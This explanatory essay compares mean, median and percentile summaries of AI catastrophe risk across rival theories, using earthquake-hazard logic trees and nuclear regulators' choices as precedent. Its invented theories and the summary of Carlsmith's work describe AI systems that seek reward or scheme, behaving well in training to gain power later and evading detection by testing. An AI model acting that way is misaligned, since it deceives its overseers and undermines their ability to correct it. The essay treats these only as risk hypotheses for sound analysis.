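# Mean, median or fractile: summarising AI risk across rival theories

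## Rival theories, their weights and the ways to summarise them

Estimates of the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, rest on theories of how very capable AI systems will behave, because there are no past cases to count. The probability of catastrophe may be 0.1% under one theory and 80% under another. Someone who is unsure which theory is true can weight each by how likely they think it is, which gives a distribution of risk estimates. But many decisions, such as whether to license a system or how much to spend on making it safe, require a single number. The usual candidates are the mean of the distribution, its median, and an upper fractile such as the 95th percentile. When the theories differ by a factor approaching a thousand, these candidates can differ by a factor of ten or more, so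 it matters which one is used.

Surveys of experts suggest how much the choice of summary matters. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the estimates of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so two honest summaries of the same answers can differ by more than a factor of three. Pooling many people's answers raises problems of its own, and some forecasters do it by averaging odds instead of probabilities. It is simpler when one person or agency divides its own belief among several theories.

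### Branches, weights and two kinds of uncertainty

The method for doing this comes from earthquake engineering. *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, by Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, traces it to a 1984 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues. PSHA is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often strong shaking will occur at a place. Large earthquakes are so rare at any one site that engineers designing nuclear plants and other critical structures have to weigh rival models against each other.

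A logic tree is a diagram that lets an analyst combine the results of alternative models. Each model is a branch, and its weight is the share of belief the analyst gives it. The weights sum to one. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a program that calculates earthquake hazard, allows users to read the weight as either a probability or a degree of confidence, and engineers still dispute which reading is right. The conditional risk of a branch is the probability of catastrophe if that branch is true.

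Zanetti (2023) explains in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that when a tree forks more than once, the weight of a complete path is the product of the weights along it. An analyst might give 0.2 to the view that training will leave AI systems with long-term goals of their own, and 0.3 to the view that systems with such goals would fake good behaviour to protect those goals. The path through both views has a weight of 0.06.

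Marzocchi and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with coins. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. Tom has three, with probabilities 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Somebody picks one of the boys at random, and that boy picks one of his coins at random and tosses it. Each of Tim's coins has a weight of 0.25 (one half times one half), and each of Tom's has a weight of about 0.17 (one half times one third). Multiplying each coin's probability of heads by its weight and adding the five products gives an overall probability of 0.54.

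The coin example also illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Not knowing which coin is in play is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and would disappear if someone showed you the coin. The way a known coin falls is aleatory variability, which a model treats as chance. The boundary between the two is partly a choice. In the US National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel reviewing guidelines for seismic studies considered a coin that had landed but that nobody had looked at. The uncertainty was all aleatory before the toss and all epistemic afterwards, yet a rational person would bet exactly the same way.

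Marzocchi and colleagues then suppose instead that the same unknown boy tosses the same unknown coin every time. The weighted average is still 0.54, but in the long run heads will come up 30%, 40%, 70% or 80% of the time, depending on the coin. Rival theories of AI are much more like this second version than the first, because the true theory does not change from year to year. An average over theories therefore describes the beliefs of someone who does not know which theory is true, and it will usually not match the risk under any of them.

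Some AI risk modellers already use the distinction, though for a narrower purpose. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for each quantity in a model of, say, an AI-assisted attack. The interval represents the expert's epistemic uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". It does not cover the possibility that the whole model is wrong, which is what weights on rival theories are meant to capture.

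### Four theories of advanced AI

The following four theories and all their numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Under theory A (benign generalisation), training teaches AI systems roughly what their developers intended, and this carries over to new situations. Under theory B (small correctable failures), systems go wrong fairly often, but in limited ways that developers notice and repair. Under theory C (systematic reward-seeking), systems pursue whatever earned high scores in training, even when it differs from what their developers intended. Under theory D (scheming by default), systems have their own aims and behave well in training so that they can gain power later.

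| Theory | Weight | Conditional risk | Running total of weight | Weight × risk | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, benign generalisation | 0.45 | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.045% | 0.6% |
| B, small correctable failures | 0.30 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.30% | 4.3% |
| C, systematic reward-seeking | 0.19 | 10% | 0.94 | 1.90% | 27% |
| D, scheming by default | 0.06 | 80% | 1.00 | 4.80% | 68% |

Although the numbers are made up, the theories resemble some in the literature. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes four kinds of model that training might produce. "Training saints" pursue the goal that the training process specifies. Misgeneralised models pursue some other goal, without aiming at reward. "Reward-on-the-episode seekers" want the reward itself, and schemers want it as a means to power for themselves or other AIs. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research,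 widens the reward-seeking category to include systems that seek influence over how the deployed AI behaves, or something that leads almost directly to that influence. Both classifications sort AI systems by motive, while Theories A to D also include assumptions about how much harm the motives would cause and how well people would cope.

Testing may not settle which theory is right. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about predicting AI motives from what training selects for, very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. A long record of good behaviour is good evidence against theories that predict frequent visible failures, but much weaker evidence against theory D, on which a schemer would produce the same record. So a careful person may have to keep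 some weight on several of these theories for a long time, and adjust those weights only slowly.

### Computing the mean, the median and the fractiles

Mean risk is the sum over branches of weight times conditional risk:

0.45 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.19 × 10% + 0.06 × 80% = 7.0%

The mean is 7.0% (7.045% before rounding). Theory D has 6% of the weight but contributes 4.8 percentage points, or 68% of the mean. Theories C and D together contribute 95%. Theory A has the most weight but hardly affects the mean, which would still round to 7.0% if A's conditional risk were zero instead of 0.1%.

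Median risk is the value with half of the total weight on either side. If the theories are listed from lowest to highest conditional risk, the median is the conditional risk of the first theory that brings the running total of weights to at least one half. Theory A brings the total to 0.45 and Theory B brings it to 0.75, so the median is B's conditional risk, 1%.

Other fractiles work the same way. A fractile is the value below which a given share of the weight lies, and a percentile is a fractile with the share given in hundredths. The running total of the weights passes 0.84 at theory C and 0.95 at theory D, so the 84th percentile is 10% and the 95th is 80%. Analysts like the 84th percentile because it lies one standard deviation above the middle of a bell curve. The same set of beliefs can therefore be correctly summarised as 1%, 7%, 10% or 80%.

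With so few branches, the choice of rule for reading off a fractile can change the result. The rule above takes the first conditional risk at which the running total reaches the stated share, so every fractile is the risk on one of the theories. OpenQuake instead interpolates between the points. Straight-line interpolation would put the median of the four-theory example at 0.25% and the 95th percentile at about 22%, neither of which is the risk on any theory in the table. The choice of rule seldom matters in seismic work because the trees are so large. Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland*, describe a tree with 6,885 branches for a single site.

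The mean in the example is seven times the median, and three quarters of the weight lies on theories with a conditional risk below the mean, because the distribution has a long upper tail. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, a set of earthquake maps for the United States, includes a warning that outlier branches can dominate the average and a map of the percentile at which the mean falls in each place. The gap between mean and median is usually smaller for earthquakes. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, examined thirty studies of sites for nuclear plants and similar structures and found that the mean was mostly 1.0 to 1.5 times the median. Those are ratios of shaking strength at a fixed yearly frequency. The corresponding ratios of frequency are larger, perhaps up to four given how steeply frequency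 falls as shaking gets stronger, but a factor of seven would still be unusually large.

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas also caution against using the ratio to measure how uncertain an analysis is. It mainly reflects how lopsided the distribution is. A person who gives equal weight to 10%, 40% and 70% is very uncertain, but their mean and median are both 40%.

### What happens when the weights change

Nobody can defend a weight of 0.06 against one of 0.04 with much confidence, so it matters how far each summary moves when the weights change. Shifting weight from one theory to another changes the mean by the weight shifted times the difference between the two conditional risks. Moving one percentage point of weight from D to B lowers the mean by 0.79 percentage points, and moving one from B to A lowers it by 0.009 percentage points.

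| Change in the weights | Mean | Median | 84th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 1% | 10% | 80% |
| 5 points from D to B | 3.1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 points from D to C | 5.6% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 points from C to B | 6.1% | 1% | 1% | 80% |
| 6 points from B to A | 6.99% | 0.1% | 10% | 80% |

Moving 5 points from D to B more than halves the mean and cuts the 95th percentile from 80% to 10%, but leaves the median unchanged. Someone who gives only the median would report no change despite having become far less worried about scheming. Moving 6 points from B to A barely changes the mean (6.99% against 7.045%), but the median falls tenfold, to 0.1%, because theory A now holds more than half the weight (51%).

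So no summary is stable under every change. The mean moves smoothly, and in this example nearly all of its movement comes from the weight and conditional risk of the most dangerous theory. A fractile stays still until a running total of the weights crosses its mark, then jumps to the next theory's figure, so its fragility depends on how close a running total is to that mark. Shifting one percentage point of weight could cut the 95th percentile to an eighth of its value, even though it looks like a cautious choice.

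The conditional risks can change as well as the weights. If the risk on theory D were 40% instead of 80%, the mean would be 4.6% and the 95th percentile 40%. The median would remain 1% for any risk on theory D from 1% to 100%. Whether this stability is a strength depends on how much one trusts estimates for extreme theories.

Shifts of a few points are easy to produce. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an expert who puts too much weight on a recent, high-profile failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk. Sincere experts can differ by more than that. Carlsmith's subjective probability of scheming is about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed, somewhat-better-than-human system that understands its own situation. Carlsmith describes this as a gut estimate, and it concerns the system's motives, not whether a catastrophe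 follows. But suppose someone adopted 25% as the weight of theory D and scaled down the other three in proportion. The mean would triple to about 22% and the 84th percentile would rise from 10% to 80%, while the median would remain 1%.

### Risk estimates, outcomes and the favourite theory

People who talk about "the median case" or "the 95th-percentile scenario" may have any of three quantities in mind.

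The tables above give fractiles of the risk estimates. To find the 95% fractile, one ranks the theories from the lowest conditional risk to the highest and adds up their weights until the total reaches 95%. The fractile is the conditional risk under the theory reached at that point, a probability of 80% in this case.

A fractile of the outcomes describes what actually happens, and in the simplest case there are only two possibilities, catastrophe or no catastrophe. The weights in the example give catastrophe a probability of 7.0%. If we rank outcomes from best to worst, everything up to about the 93rd percentile is "no catastrophe" and everything beyond it is "catastrophe". The median outcome is therefore "no catastrophe", but this is very weak reassurance because it would be equally true if the mean risk were 1% or 49%. The 95th-percentile outcome is catastrophe itself, not an 80% chance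 of it. Moving 5 points of weight from D to B lowers the mean to 3.1% and changes the 95th-percentile outcome to "no catastrophe".

The most heavily weighted theory in the example, theory A, gives a conditional risk of 0.1%, which is a tenth of the median and a seventieth of the mean. A person who says "I think AI will most likely generalise well, so the risk is about one in a thousand" has reported the risk on their favourite theory and ignored the other 55% of their belief. Which theory has the largest weight can also depend on how finely an analyst divides them. If the analyst splits theory A into two versions, with weights of 0.23 and 0.22 and the same conditional risk of 0.1%, theory B has the largest weight, at 0.30, although nobody's beliefs have changed. The mean and all the fractiles do not change.

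Relabelling can also change fractiles. The National Academies panel pointed out that every fractile, including the median, depends on which uncertainties an analyst classes as epistemic and which as aleatory, whereas the mean hazard does not. Suppose that the 80% risk on theory D reflects ignorance about whether existing safeguards would stop a scheming system. An analyst could treat that ignorance as chance and keep a single branch, or split theory D into a branch on which the safeguards fail, with a weight of 0.048 and a risk of 100%, and a branch on which they hold, with a weight of 0.012 and a risk of zero. The mean is 7.0% either way, but the split lowers the 95th percentile from 80% to 10%, because the weight on theories with a risk of 10% or less is now 0.952. If the analyst treated all chance as ignorance, every branch would have a risk of either zero or 100%, and the fractiles of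 the risk estimates would be the same as the fractiles of the outcomes.

### The assumption that exactly one theory is true

The calculation assumes that exactly one branch is true, so the theories must be mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. The OpenQuake manual describes the first condition as relatively easy to accept and the second as harder, because it presumes a complete knowledge of the alternatives that nobody can take for granted.

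It is also doubtful that the AI theories are mutually exclusive. Carlsmith notes that a single model's motives can be a mixture of the types, and systems from different companies might belong to different types. Suppose one reward-seeking system carries theory C's 10% risk, one scheming system carries theory D's 80%, and the two dangers are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 82%, which is higher than on either theory alone. No set of weights on A, B, C and D could produce that number, because an average cannot exceed the largest figure being averaged. An analyst who takes this possibility seriously has to add it as a separate branch.

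A missing theory affects some summaries more than others. Suppose one reserves 4% of belief for a theory nobody has thought of yet and scales down the four known theories to make room. The risk conditional on the unknown theory could be anything from zero to 100%, so the mean could be anywhere from 6.8% to 10.8%, while the median, 84th percentile and 95th percentile keep their original values.

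## What nuclear regulators use, and how they came to it

Nuclear regulators have been choosing between means, medians and other fractiles for decades, because they have to decide how strong an earthquake a plant must survive at sites where experts disagree about the hazard. They have not settled on one. US agencies moved from medians to means, Finland still used the median in 2023, and a survey found that Germany used one fractile in the north and another in the south. Some of the reasons for these choices were statistical, while others had to do with distrust of one expert, consistency with existing plants, or the wording of a law.

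### Reading a design level from a hazard curve

A hazard curve gives the yearly frequency with which shaking at a site exceeds each level of strength. Engineers often measure strength as peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Each branch of a logic tree produces its own curve. At each level of shaking, an analyst can take the weighted mean, the median or another fractile of the frequencies on all the branches. Joining these points gives a mean curve, a median curve, an 84th percentile curve and so on.

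To set a design level, an engineer picks a yearly frequency, finds where the chosen curve reaches it, and reads off the shaking at that point. Mäntyniemi and colleagues explain that the engineer must decide both which frequency to use and which curve to read. A rule's strictness depends on both choices.

Mäntyniemi and colleagues analysed calculations for Olkiluoto, a nuclear site in Finland, in which shaking exceeds 0.1 g about once in 117,000 years on the median curve and about once in 86,000 years on the mean curve. A plant designed for 0.1 g would therefore meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the median curve but not on the mean curve.

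The choice of frequency can offset the difference between the mean and the median. Finland's rule uses the median curve at 1 in 100,000 a year. At Olkiluoto, the mean curve gives the same design level at about 1 in 79,000. Belgium and Switzerland use the mean curve at 1 in 10,000, so at Olkiluoto their rule would demand less of a plant than Finland's does, even though the mean sounds like the more cautious choice.

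The choice of curve matters most for very rare shaking. At a Finnish plant site, the mean and median curves are nearly the same at the frequencies that matter for ordinary houses and offices. The mean is still closer to the median than to the 84th percentile at 1 in 100,000 a year, about halfway between them at 1 in a million, and closer to the 84th percentile at 1 in 10 million.

A limit on AI risk would work the same way. The four-theory example has a median of 1% and a mean of 7.0%, so it would pass a 2% limit on the median but fail a 5% limit on the mean, although the 5% limit sounds more lenient.

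### The Livermore and EPRI studies

The choice became a serious practical problem in the United States after two large studies in the 1980s estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern states. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) did one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did the other for a group of electric utilities.

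Cornell (1991), in *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard Curves*, compared the results at about 70 sites. The two studies had quite similar medians but very different uncertainty about them. The US Department of Energy (DOE) quantified the difference in its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves*, a standard it approved in 1992 and amended in 1996. DOE calculated that, for shaking of 0.20 g, the 85th percentile of the estimated frequency was typically about 3.5 times the median in the EPRI study and about 11.2 times the median in the LLNL study.

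Cornell also explained why a wide spread raises the mean so much. Estimates of rare events often range over a factor of a hundred or more. On a logarithmic scale they may be fairly symmetrical, with as much weight on values ten times the median as on values a tenth of it. On an ordinary scale, the high values raise the average far more than the low ones lower it. For example, three equally weighted estimates of 1, 10 and 100 in a million have a median of 10 but a mean of 37 in a million. The mean of a rare-event analysis is therefore often as high as the 85th percentile.

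Part of the disagreement came from how the two studies consulted their experts. EPRI worked with teams, and held a workshop on ground motion before selecting three models of how shaking weakens with distance. LLNL took its models from five individual experts and asked others how often earthquakes occur. Some of the resulting ranges were hard to believe. Risk Engineering, a consulting firm whose review DOE summarised, pointed to one expert's range for earthquakes above magnitude 5 around Charleston, South Carolina, which ran from one every 20 days to one every 2,290 years. The firm thought LLNL had not given its experts enough feedback to compare their answers with the historical record.

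The most troublesome contribution came from one of the five ground-motion experts, identified in the documents only as attenuation expert 5. Expert 5 had used data from the western United States to build a model for the east. Two reviewers questioned the method and the model's fit to recordings of eastern earthquakes. DOE noted that LLNL itself had recognised that expert 5 could dominate the upper fractiles of its results, particularly at rock sites. Leaving expert 5 out reduced the typical ratio of the 85th percentile to the median from 11.2 to 7.2, which was still about twice EPRI's.

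The medians had this problem too. The DOE figures below are ratios of the LLNL median frequency to the EPRI median frequency for shaking of 0.20 g. Each figure is the median ratio over the sites in a group.

| Sites | With expert 5 | Without expert 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 |
| Rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 |

The LLNL median was typically 67% higher than EPRI's when expert 5 was included, but the difference almost disappeared when expert 5 was left out. The average ratio over all sites was higher in both cases (2.78 with expert 5 and 1.69 without) because it gives more weight to the sites where the studies disagreed most. To allow for expert 5's effect, DOE instructed engineers to divide the median result by 1.2 where a site had only LLNL results that included expert 5.

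The median moved because expert 5 had a fifth of the weight, which is enough to shift it. If the five experts had equal weight and all of expert 5's estimates lay above everybody else's, removing expert 5 would move the median to what had been the 40th percentile. Theory D in the four-theory example, by contrast, has only 6% of the weight, and removing it would leave the median at 1%. In a large logic tree, the estimates on different branches lie close together, so a change in the weights nearly always moves the median somewhat.

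### The Energy Department's corrected median

DOE had to address the two studies because it was responsible for its own nuclear facilities, such as the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Its orders required design levels to be based on mean estimates. But when DOE plotted the two studies' results for Savannah River together, the means were extremely far apart, while the medians were broadly consistent.

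A working group met the investigators in March 1991 and decided not to use the mean curve from either LLNL or EPRI. The LLNL mean depended heavily on the part of the distribution above about the 90th percentile at Savannah River, and at most sites the mean curve lay above the 85th percentile. The group doubted that fractiles this high described realistic earthquake activity, although DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* reports that this judgement was controversial. By contrast, the group worried that EPRI's study had understated its uncertainty, because it used so few ground-motion models. One of EPRI's teams had also not fully accounted for past earthquakes near Savannah River.

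The group still held that a rule calling for a single design value should use the mean rather than the median. But it trusted neither of the available means, so it proposed a "pseudo-mean", which DOE said should not use fractiles below the 15th percentile or above the 85th.

The procedure in the DOE standard had three main steps:

1. Take the median curve from each study, leaving expert 5 out of the LLNL results.
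2. Read each curve at the required frequency, and take the geometric average of the two accelerations (the square root of their product).
3. Multiply the result by 1.80 if the required frequency is 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000 a year, or by 1.65 if it is 1 in 5,000.

For example, if the two medians at an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 were 0.08 g and 0.125 g, their geometric average would be 0.10 g and the design level would be 0.18 g.

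The multiplier was meant to raise a median to roughly where a believable mean would be. Cornell started from the ratio of the 85th percentile to the median, which was about 3.5 for EPRI and about twice that for LLNL without expert 5. The DOE appendix that gives the derivation takes the geometric average of the two, which is about 5. A rough calculation leads from this ratio to the published factor. If the frequency estimates follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), an 85th percentile five times the median implies a mean about 3.3 times the median. If doubling the strength of shaking makes it four times as rare, a ratio of 3.3 in frequency corresponds to about 1.8 in strength.

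So the corrected median did allow for the upper tail, but it used the same multiplier for every site, even those where the experts had unusually good reasons to be uncertain.

Later results gave the department some support. LLNL's earthquake experts narrowed their ranges, and expert 5 changed the disputed model. In preliminary new results for Savannah River, the mean frequency of shaking above 0.20 g fell by a factor of about eight. According to DOE, the corrected median without expert 5 matched the revised mean better than the version with expert 5 did. This evidence is only partly independent, because the revised figures came from mostly the same experts, after reviewers had criticised their earlier answers.

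A simple version of this approach for AI would average only the weight between the 15th and 85th percentiles. In the four-theory example, that gives 1.9% instead of 7.0%, and theory D has no influence on the result whatever its conditional risk. Excluding theory D would be reasonable if its figure came from a model that fitted the evidence badly, but a serious mistake if it were merely an unpopular theory that might be true. The reviewers of expert 5 had recordings of real eastern earthquakes to help them tell these cases apart, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

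DOE cancelled the standard in October 2001. By then it had another, *Natural Phenomena Hazards Assessment Criteria* (amended 2002), which required engineers to use the mean hazard curve. The more lasting response to the dispute was a change in how studies consult experts. In the mid-1990s NRC, DOE and EPRI sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which drew up a procedure with four levels of increasing complexity and cost. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* traces the committee's origin to the disagreement between the two studies, including the difference in their means. In the more demanding studies, experts discuss the data and the rival models in workshops and see how preliminary choices affect the calculated hazard before they settle on final weights. This deals with unrealistic branches before anyone calculates a mean, so there is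 less need to discard part of the distribution afterwards.

### Regulatory Guides 1.165 and 1.208

The NRC publishes regulatory guides that describe methods its staff will accept. Applicants may use other methods if they can justify them. Regulatory Guide 1.165, the earlier of the two main guides on earthquakes, relied on medians.

To find the acceptable frequency for Guide 1.165, NRC looked at 29 nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, chosen to represent relatively recent designs. For each site it found the median probability that shaking would exceed the level the plant had been designed for. It then took the median of the 29 results as the reference probability. NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007) describes the purpose as keeping new designs about as conservative as recent licensing decisions.

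This approach had a practical advantage. If a hazard model exaggerated the danger everywhere by the same factor, it would raise both the reference probability and the estimate for a new site, so the two errors would largely cancel. The drawback was that the reference probability reflected what regulators had already accepted, as measured by a particular set of hazard estimates, rather than anyone's judgement about how often damage would be acceptable.

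In March 2007 NRC issued the document as Regulatory Guide 1.208, an alternative to the older guide. It set an explicit target, a mean frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for the "onset of significant inelastic deformation", the point at which a structure begins to deform permanently instead of springing back. NRC defined the target by this early stage of damage rather than by structural failure. One of its aims was for plants to perform about equally well whether earthquakes at their sites were frequent or rare.

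For a target of this kind, engineers need both a hazard curve and a fragility curve, which gives the probability of damage at each level of shaking. Mäntyniemi and colleagues describe how to combine the two, using a generic example in which a reactor core melts. Suppose shaking between 0.45 g and 0.55 g occurs 0.0011 times a year, and the core has a 50% chance of melting each time. This band of shaking then contributes 0.00055 core melts a year. Adding the contributions from every band gives the total. The same sum works with mean values throughout, because the mean of a total equals the total of the means. Medians do not generally add up this way, which is one of the arguments for using means in risk calculations.

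The new guide changed both the summary and the standard it had to meet, so its use of a mean does not by itself show that it was stricter. A similar problem arose when NRC considered an application from Private Fuel Storage, a company that wanted to build a store for spent reactor fuel. The NRC staff supported an exemption that would let the company design for an earthquake with a return period of 2,000 years, partly on the ground that a store is less hazardous than a reactor. Opponents objected that the staff had made incorrect assumptions about how mean and median frequencies were related, both at eastern reactors and at the proposed store. Comparing the store's mean with the reactors' medians would be misleading unless one knew how far apart the mean and median were in each place.

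### Yucca Mountain: from the median to the mean

The clearest example of a regulator changing its mind is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the radiation standards for the proposed radioactive waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Congress required these standards to be "based upon and consistent with" the recommendations of the National Academy of Sciences.

EPA's first standards, from 2001, applied for 10,000 years after the repository closed. In 2004 a court struck down this limit, because the Academy had recommended judging the repository at the time of greatest risk, which might be hundreds of thousands of years away. EPA therefore had to write a rule for projections up to a million years ahead.

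In 2005 EPA proposed limiting the mean of the projected doses to 0.15 millisieverts (mSv) a year for the first 10,000 years after closure, and the median to 3.5 mSv a year from then until a million years after closure. For comparison, it cited an estimate of about 3 mSv a year for average natural background radiation in the United States.

EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), the final rule, explains why the agency had preferred the median. Some extremely improbable combinations of assumptions in the computer projections could produce very high doses, and a few such results could strongly influence the mean and make it unrepresentative of the rest. EPA also thought that analysts might respond to the great uncertainty of the distant future by adding cautious assumptions, perhaps too many, which would make extreme results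 more likely. It chose the median because it wanted a measure of where most of the projections lay.

The final rule nevertheless adopted the arithmetic mean for the whole million years. The most important comments had pointed to a sentence in the Academy's report that recommended comparing mean values with the standards. EPA explained that using the mean at all times was straightforward and clearly consistent with that recommendation, as the law required. It also fit the intent of EPA's general standards for radioactive waste and how they had been applied at another repository. In its explanation, EPA did not dispute its earlier point about extreme results. Yucca Mountain is therefore good evidence that a regulator can use the mean even for very uncertain projections, but weaker evidence that EPA came to reject the statistical argument for the median.

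EPA lowered the dose limit at the same time, from 3.5 to 1 mSv a year. It had derived the first figure from the difference in natural background radiation between Colorado and Amargosa Valley, near the site, but it did not base the new figure on background radiation. For projections with a long upper tail, switching from the median to the mean made the standard stricter still. Suppose the mean projected dose was three times the median. The proposed rule would have allowed a median of up to 3.5 mSv. The final rule limited the mean to 1 mSv, and therefore the median to about 0.33 mSv, making the standard roughly ten times as strict. The lower limit would account for a factor of 3.5, and the switch from the median to the mean for a factor of 3.

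EPA kept one protection against far-fetched scenarios, a cut-off that let analysts leave out very unlikely events. NRC, which would decide whether the repository met the standards, adopted both the mean and the new dose limit in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009).

### Practice in Europe

Between 2015 and 2018, the Finnish nuclear regulator and the research centre VTT surveyed how countries used seismic hazard results for nuclear plants. Mäntyniemi and colleagues report answers from nine countries. The most common choice was the mean, at a frequency of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 a year. Belgium, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all used the mean. Germany used a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year throughout, with the 84th percentile in the north and the median in the south.

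Finland's rule, as it stood in January 2023, also set a minimum design level of 0.1 g, whatever the median curve showed. Plants had to cope with more extreme earthquakes too, for which the regulator suggested a frequency of about 1 in 10 million a year or an acceleration about twice the design level. Mäntyniemi and colleagues worked out what switching from the median to the mean would involve at three Finnish sites.

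| Site | Mean ÷ median shaking at 1 in 100,000 a year | Mean ÷ median frequency of shaking above 0.1 g | Frequency at which the mean gives the current design level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loviisa | 1.47 | 1.76 | 1 in 62,000 a year |
| Hanhikivi | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1 in 64,000 a year |
| Olkiluoto | 1.21 | 1.37 | 1 in 79,000 a year |

The first two columns of ratios are for peak ground acceleration. Engineers also look at the strength of shaking at particular rates of vibration, because different structures respond to different rates. Across the rates in the study, switching to the mean at 1 in 100,000 a year would raise the design level by 16% to 54%. At 1 in 10 million, it would rise by 24% to 104%. These calculations came from a project that explored how sensitive the results were to their inputs, and were not intended as official design values.

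Finland could avoid most of this increase by changing the frequency along with the curve, but no single frequency would leave the values at all three sites unchanged. Mäntyniemi and colleagues say that an update would not be trivial, given Finland's long tradition of using the median. They recommend that future studies report the mean, the median and the 5th, 16th, 84th and 95th percentiles, so that later decision-makers have them all.

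### How large the gap is in practice

The Finnish ratios are fairly ordinary. In the thirty site studies that Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared, the mean shaking at a given frequency was most often about 1.2 times the median, though a few studies had ratios two or three times as large.

LLNL's study of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, published in a 1994 NRC report, was the clearest high outlier for uncertainty. Its spread was roughly double the average, and a later study of the same plant found much less uncertainty. This fits DOE's suspicion that the LLNL distributions were too wide but does not prove it, because a typical amount of uncertainty may not be right for a particular site, and Aldama-Bustos and Douglas warn analysts against anchoring on earlier studies.

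They also found, unexpectedly, that the amount of uncertainty was much the same for common and rare shaking. This seems to conflict with the Finnish results, where the mean moves further above the median as shaking becomes rarer. A formula that Aldama-Bustos and Douglas use helps to reconcile the two. If all the uncertainty came from the ground-motion model, the ratio *R* of mean to median shaking would be

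*R* = exp(*k*σ² ÷ 2),

where σ measures the uncertainty about the strength of shaking, on a logarithmic scale, and *k* measures how steeply the hazard curve falls. In the thirty studies *k* was mostly between 1.5 and 3.5. With σ fixed at 0.5, the ratio is 1.21 when *k* is 1.5 and 1.55 when *k* is 3.5. Hazard curves usually get steeper as shaking becomes rarer, so the mean can pull away from the median even if experts are no more uncertain than before.

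When mean and median shaking differ by only 20%, a regulator can choose the mean without greatly changing what engineers have to build. The original LLNL study is the closest parallel to the four-theory example. Its 85th percentile was typically 11.2 times its median, compared with ten times in the example (10% against 1%). Faced with that spread, DOE was unwilling to use the mean it had, though it wanted a mean in principle.

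## The case for acting on the mean

DOE's preference for a mean, even when it distrusted the means it had, has a basis in decision theory. Someone who divides their belief among rival theories and has a single decision to make needs only the mean risk from the distribution. The median and the upper fractiles add nothing. This conclusion follows from five premises:

1. Exactly one branch is true.
2. The weights are the decision-maker's own probabilities for the branches.
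3. The decision-maker chooses once, with no chance to learn more first or to change course later.
4. A catastrophe costs the same whichever branch produces it, and so does its absence.
5. The decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.

### Why only the mean is left

Take any option, and let *u* be its utility if a catastrophe follows and *v* its utility if none does. On branch *i*, with weight *w*ᵢ and conditional risk *p*ᵢ, its expected utility is *p*ᵢ*u* + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*v*. The expected utility over all the branches is the weighted sum:

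Σ *w*ᵢ[*p*ᵢ*u* + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*v*] = *mu* + (1 − *m*)*v*, where *m* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

The step works because *u* and *v* are the same on every branch and the weights sum to one. *m* is the mean risk, and no other feature of the distribution affects the result. Two people with the same mean and the same utilities will rank their options the same way, even if one is certain that the risk is 7.0% and the other spreads their belief between 0.1% and 80%.

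In *Higher Order Probabilities*, Kyburg (2013) reaches this result by replacing probabilities of probabilities with a single joint distribution over theories and outcomes. Kyburg notes that a cunning bettor could take advantage of anyone whose probability for an event differed from the weighted average over their theories.

Suppose someone holds the weights in the four-theory example but treats the median, 1%, as their probability of catastrophe. They should be willing to sell, for £10, a ticket that pays £1,000 if there is a catastrophe. By their own figures, a ticket that pays £1,000 only if theory A is true and a catastrophe follows is worth £0.45, and the matching tickets for B, C and D are worth £3, £19 and £48. A bettor can sell this person all four tickets for £70.45 and buy the single ticket from them for £10. Since exactly one theory is true, the payouts cancel whatever happens,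 and the person loses £60.45. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, but the bets show that the 1% contradicts the person's other beliefs.

Some people object that multiplying a theory's conditional risk by its weight mixes a fact about the world with a state of mind. Kyburg answers with the example of a die that may be loaded. A gambler offered even money on a two at the tenth roll cares whether that roll comes up two, and the long-run frequency of twos matters only as a guide to that roll. Similarly, a person deciding whether to deploy an AI system cares whether a catastrophe will happen, and the conditional risks are guides to that.

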